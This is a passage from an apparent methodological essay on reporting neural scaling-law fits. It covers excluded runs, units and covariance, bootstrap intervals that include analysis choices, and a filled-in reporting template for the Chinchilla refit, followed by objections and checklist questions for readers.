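7. **A test on held-out larger runs.** Zhao and Ren recommend one, as does *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. The latter also advises checking the residuals, because a systematic pattern may point to a change of regime, an effect of the data mixture or an optimisation fault.
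8. **The prediction at the target scale, with an interval that includes analysis choices.** Lourie and colleagues warn that, far beyond the data, comparing two extrapolated laws amounts to comparing their estimated floors, so an interval near the data is not enough. Including the analysis choices is a proposal.

The run table should also identify which checkpoints came from the same run, so readers can check for what Krishnamachari calls pseudoreplication, counting related measurements as independent.

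Researchers who add excluded runs back also need to report which steps of the analysis use them. Besiroglu and colleagues tested the 2022 constants with the five outliers included in two ways. The test in the main text used the outliers only to estimate the covariance matrix and gave a p-value below 10^−35. The test in the appendix also used them to fit the constants and gave a p-value of 6×10^−50. Both tests reject the 2022 constants, but with less decisive results, the conclusion could depend on which test is used.

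### Units and covariance

The same constant can have very different values in two papers that use different units. Czech and colleagues obtained A = 4.0 and B = 1.05 from the Chinchilla runs, with model size in millions of parameters and data in billions of tokens. In single parameters and tokens, A is about 511 and B is about 14,100.

A suitable unit also makes rounding less harmful. Suppose a team measures data relative to 10 billion tokens, near the middle of the Chinchilla range. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 then changes the data penalty at 100 billion tokens by a factor of

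10^0.0049 ≈ 1.011

which is an error of about 1 percent instead of 13.

Standard errors without a covariance matrix can mislead in the opposite direction. In the 240-run fit, the standard error of B is 62 percent of its value, and the standard error of 0.02 for β changes the data penalty at 10 billion tokens by about 46 percent. If the two errors were independent, the penalty would be uncertain by

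√(0.62² + 0.46²) ≈ 77 percent

The real uncertainty is much smaller than the standard errors alone suggest, because changes in B and β can offset each other. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated the covariance matrix for their test, which has 15 distinct numbers for five constants, but reported only the standard errors.

### An interval that includes the analysis choices

A small change lets the bootstrap include the uncertainty from an exclusion:

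1. List the analyses that the team would defend, and give each a weight.
2. Draw each bootstrap sample from all the runs, pick one analysis at random according to the weights, and apply its exclusion rule.
3. Refit the law and record the forecast at the target budget.
4. Report the 10th and 90th percentiles of the forecasts.

The table shows how this would change the forecast at 10^26 FLOP. It combines the two Chinchilla fits, treating each forecast as normally distributed on a log scale.

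| Weight on the 240-run fit | Weight on the 245-run fit | 80 percent interval, tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.5 to 30 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.6 to 28 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 to 25 |

The upper end of the interval barely moves, because the five runs shift the forecast in only one direction. Even a weight of one quarter reduces the lower end by more than a factor of three. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the team should publish them. The interval still leaves out any analysis the team did not list, and both fits assume the same loss law.

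### The template filled in for Chinchilla

A report that meets the standard can be short. This one describes the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues and adds the results of the other fits from the calculations above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | 245 recovered from a plot, of more than 400 trained; losses accurate to about 0.01 |
| Excluded | 5 runs at about 10^19 FLOP, with losses up to 70% above those of comparable runs; cause unknown |
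| Rule | The five lowest ratios of tokens to parameters, all below 0.4; chosen after seeing the losses |
| Range, all 245 runs | N from 57 million to 16.2 billion; D from 245 million to 318 billion; D/N from 0.036 to 341 |
| Constants, 240 runs | E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43, β = 0.3658; N in parameters, D in tokens |
| Covariance | Calculated but not printed |
| Convergence | 4,500 starting points; log-likelihood of 880, against 838 for the unrounded 2022 constants; no restart with a rescaled objective reported |
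| Allocation exponent | 0.513 without the five runs, 0.567 with them |
| Held-out test | None reported |
| Forecast at 10^26 FLOP | 16 tokens per parameter without the five runs, 3.2 with them; 80% interval of 1.5 to 25 with equal weights |
| Best loss at 10^26 FLOP | 1.88 without the five runs, 1.93 with them |
| Cost of the wrong choice | About 22% of the compute if the 245-run fit is right and the laboratory follows the 240-run fit |

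Anyone can fill the gaps in the covariance, convergence and held-out rows from the public data and code, without new training runs. However, a held-out test on these runs could check predictions only up to the size of the largest one, which is far below 10^26 FLOP.

### Objections

Companies that train large models often treat their run data as a trade secret, but some have already published most of it in plots. Meta did not release the individual results behind Llama 3's fixed-compute curves, so Czech and colleagues read them from a figure. Their fit gave an exponent of 0.5368 for the growth of training tokens with compute, which rounds to the 0.537 that Meta had reported. A company that publishes a precise plot of its runs therefore gains little by withholding the underlying numbers.

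A company that publishes neither can still report how many runs it trained, how many it excluded and why, the exclusion rule and its date, the evidence of convergence, and the percentage error on held-out runs. It can also give the ranges in orders of magnitude and the factor by which the forecast changes when the excluded runs are added back to the fit.

It can even release a run table in undisclosed units. Let n = N/N₀ and d = D/D₀, where the company keeps N₀ and D₀ secret. The loss law becomes

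L = E + (A/N₀^α)/n^α + (B/D₀^β)/d^β

Outsiders can refit this law and recover E, α, β and the allocation exponent, so they can test the effect of every exclusion. They would need N₀ and D₀ from another source to recover the model sizes or the best number of tokens per parameter. The losses remain visible, and some companies would still refuse to publish them.

Such a company could publish a cryptographic hash of the table, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later sees the table can confirm that nobody has edited it since, but not that it was originally complete. Both the undisclosed units and the hash are proposals.

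A long list of alternative fits can also leave readers unsure which one to believe. A study should therefore choose one main forecast in advance and put the others in a file. Beside the main forecast, most readers need only the range across the alternatives and the choice responsible for most of that range. Krishnamachari argues that a short paragraph on where a method does not help is more credible than an unbroken series of wins. Similarly, a study is more credible if it reports that its forecast holds up only under some exclusions.

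The strongest practical objection is that the loss is nearly flat around the best split, so a moderate error in the recommended model size hardly matters. But such an error can still waste a lot of compute, as in the estimate of 6.5 percent of the budget for Llama 3. Czech and colleagues concede that, at very large budgets, the floor E would dominate the loss and every reasonable split would do equally well. In the 240-run fit, the best loss at 10^26 FLOP is still 0.06 above the floor, so that budget is not yet large enough for this to apply.

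Flatness also protects only models trained near the best split, and Czech and colleagues note that developers of small and medium-sized production models usually plan to train for longer than that. A flat minimum also does not make the loss forecast more reliable.

### Questions for a reader

A reader can judge a published forecast by taking these questions in order:

1. How many orders of magnitude of compute separate the forecast from the largest run? An exclusion that hardly matters within one order can dominate the forecast at five.
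2. How many runs did the team train, and how many did it fit? If the paper gives only one of these numbers, the effect of the exclusions is unknown.
3. Could someone who had seen only the settings and training logs reproduce the list of excluded runs? If not, the losses probably influenced the choice.
4. Were the excluded runs at the edge of the range of N, D or D/N? Those runs have the most leverage.
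5. What is the forecast with the excluded runs restored? If the data are public and the paper does not say, a refit takes little compute.
6. Is the confidence interval plausible for the number of runs? For n runs covering a range like Chinchilla's, an 80 percent interval for the allocation exponent should be roughly 0.046 × √(240/n) wide. For 400 runs, that is about 0.036, against the 0.001 published in 2022.
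7. Has the law predicted a larger run that the team kept out of the fit, and how much larger was it? A good result supports the forecast over that distance, not over the rest of the extrapolation.
8. Does the interval include other defensible exclusions, laws and fitting methods? If it reflects only the scatter among the fitted runs, the real uncertainty is probably larger.
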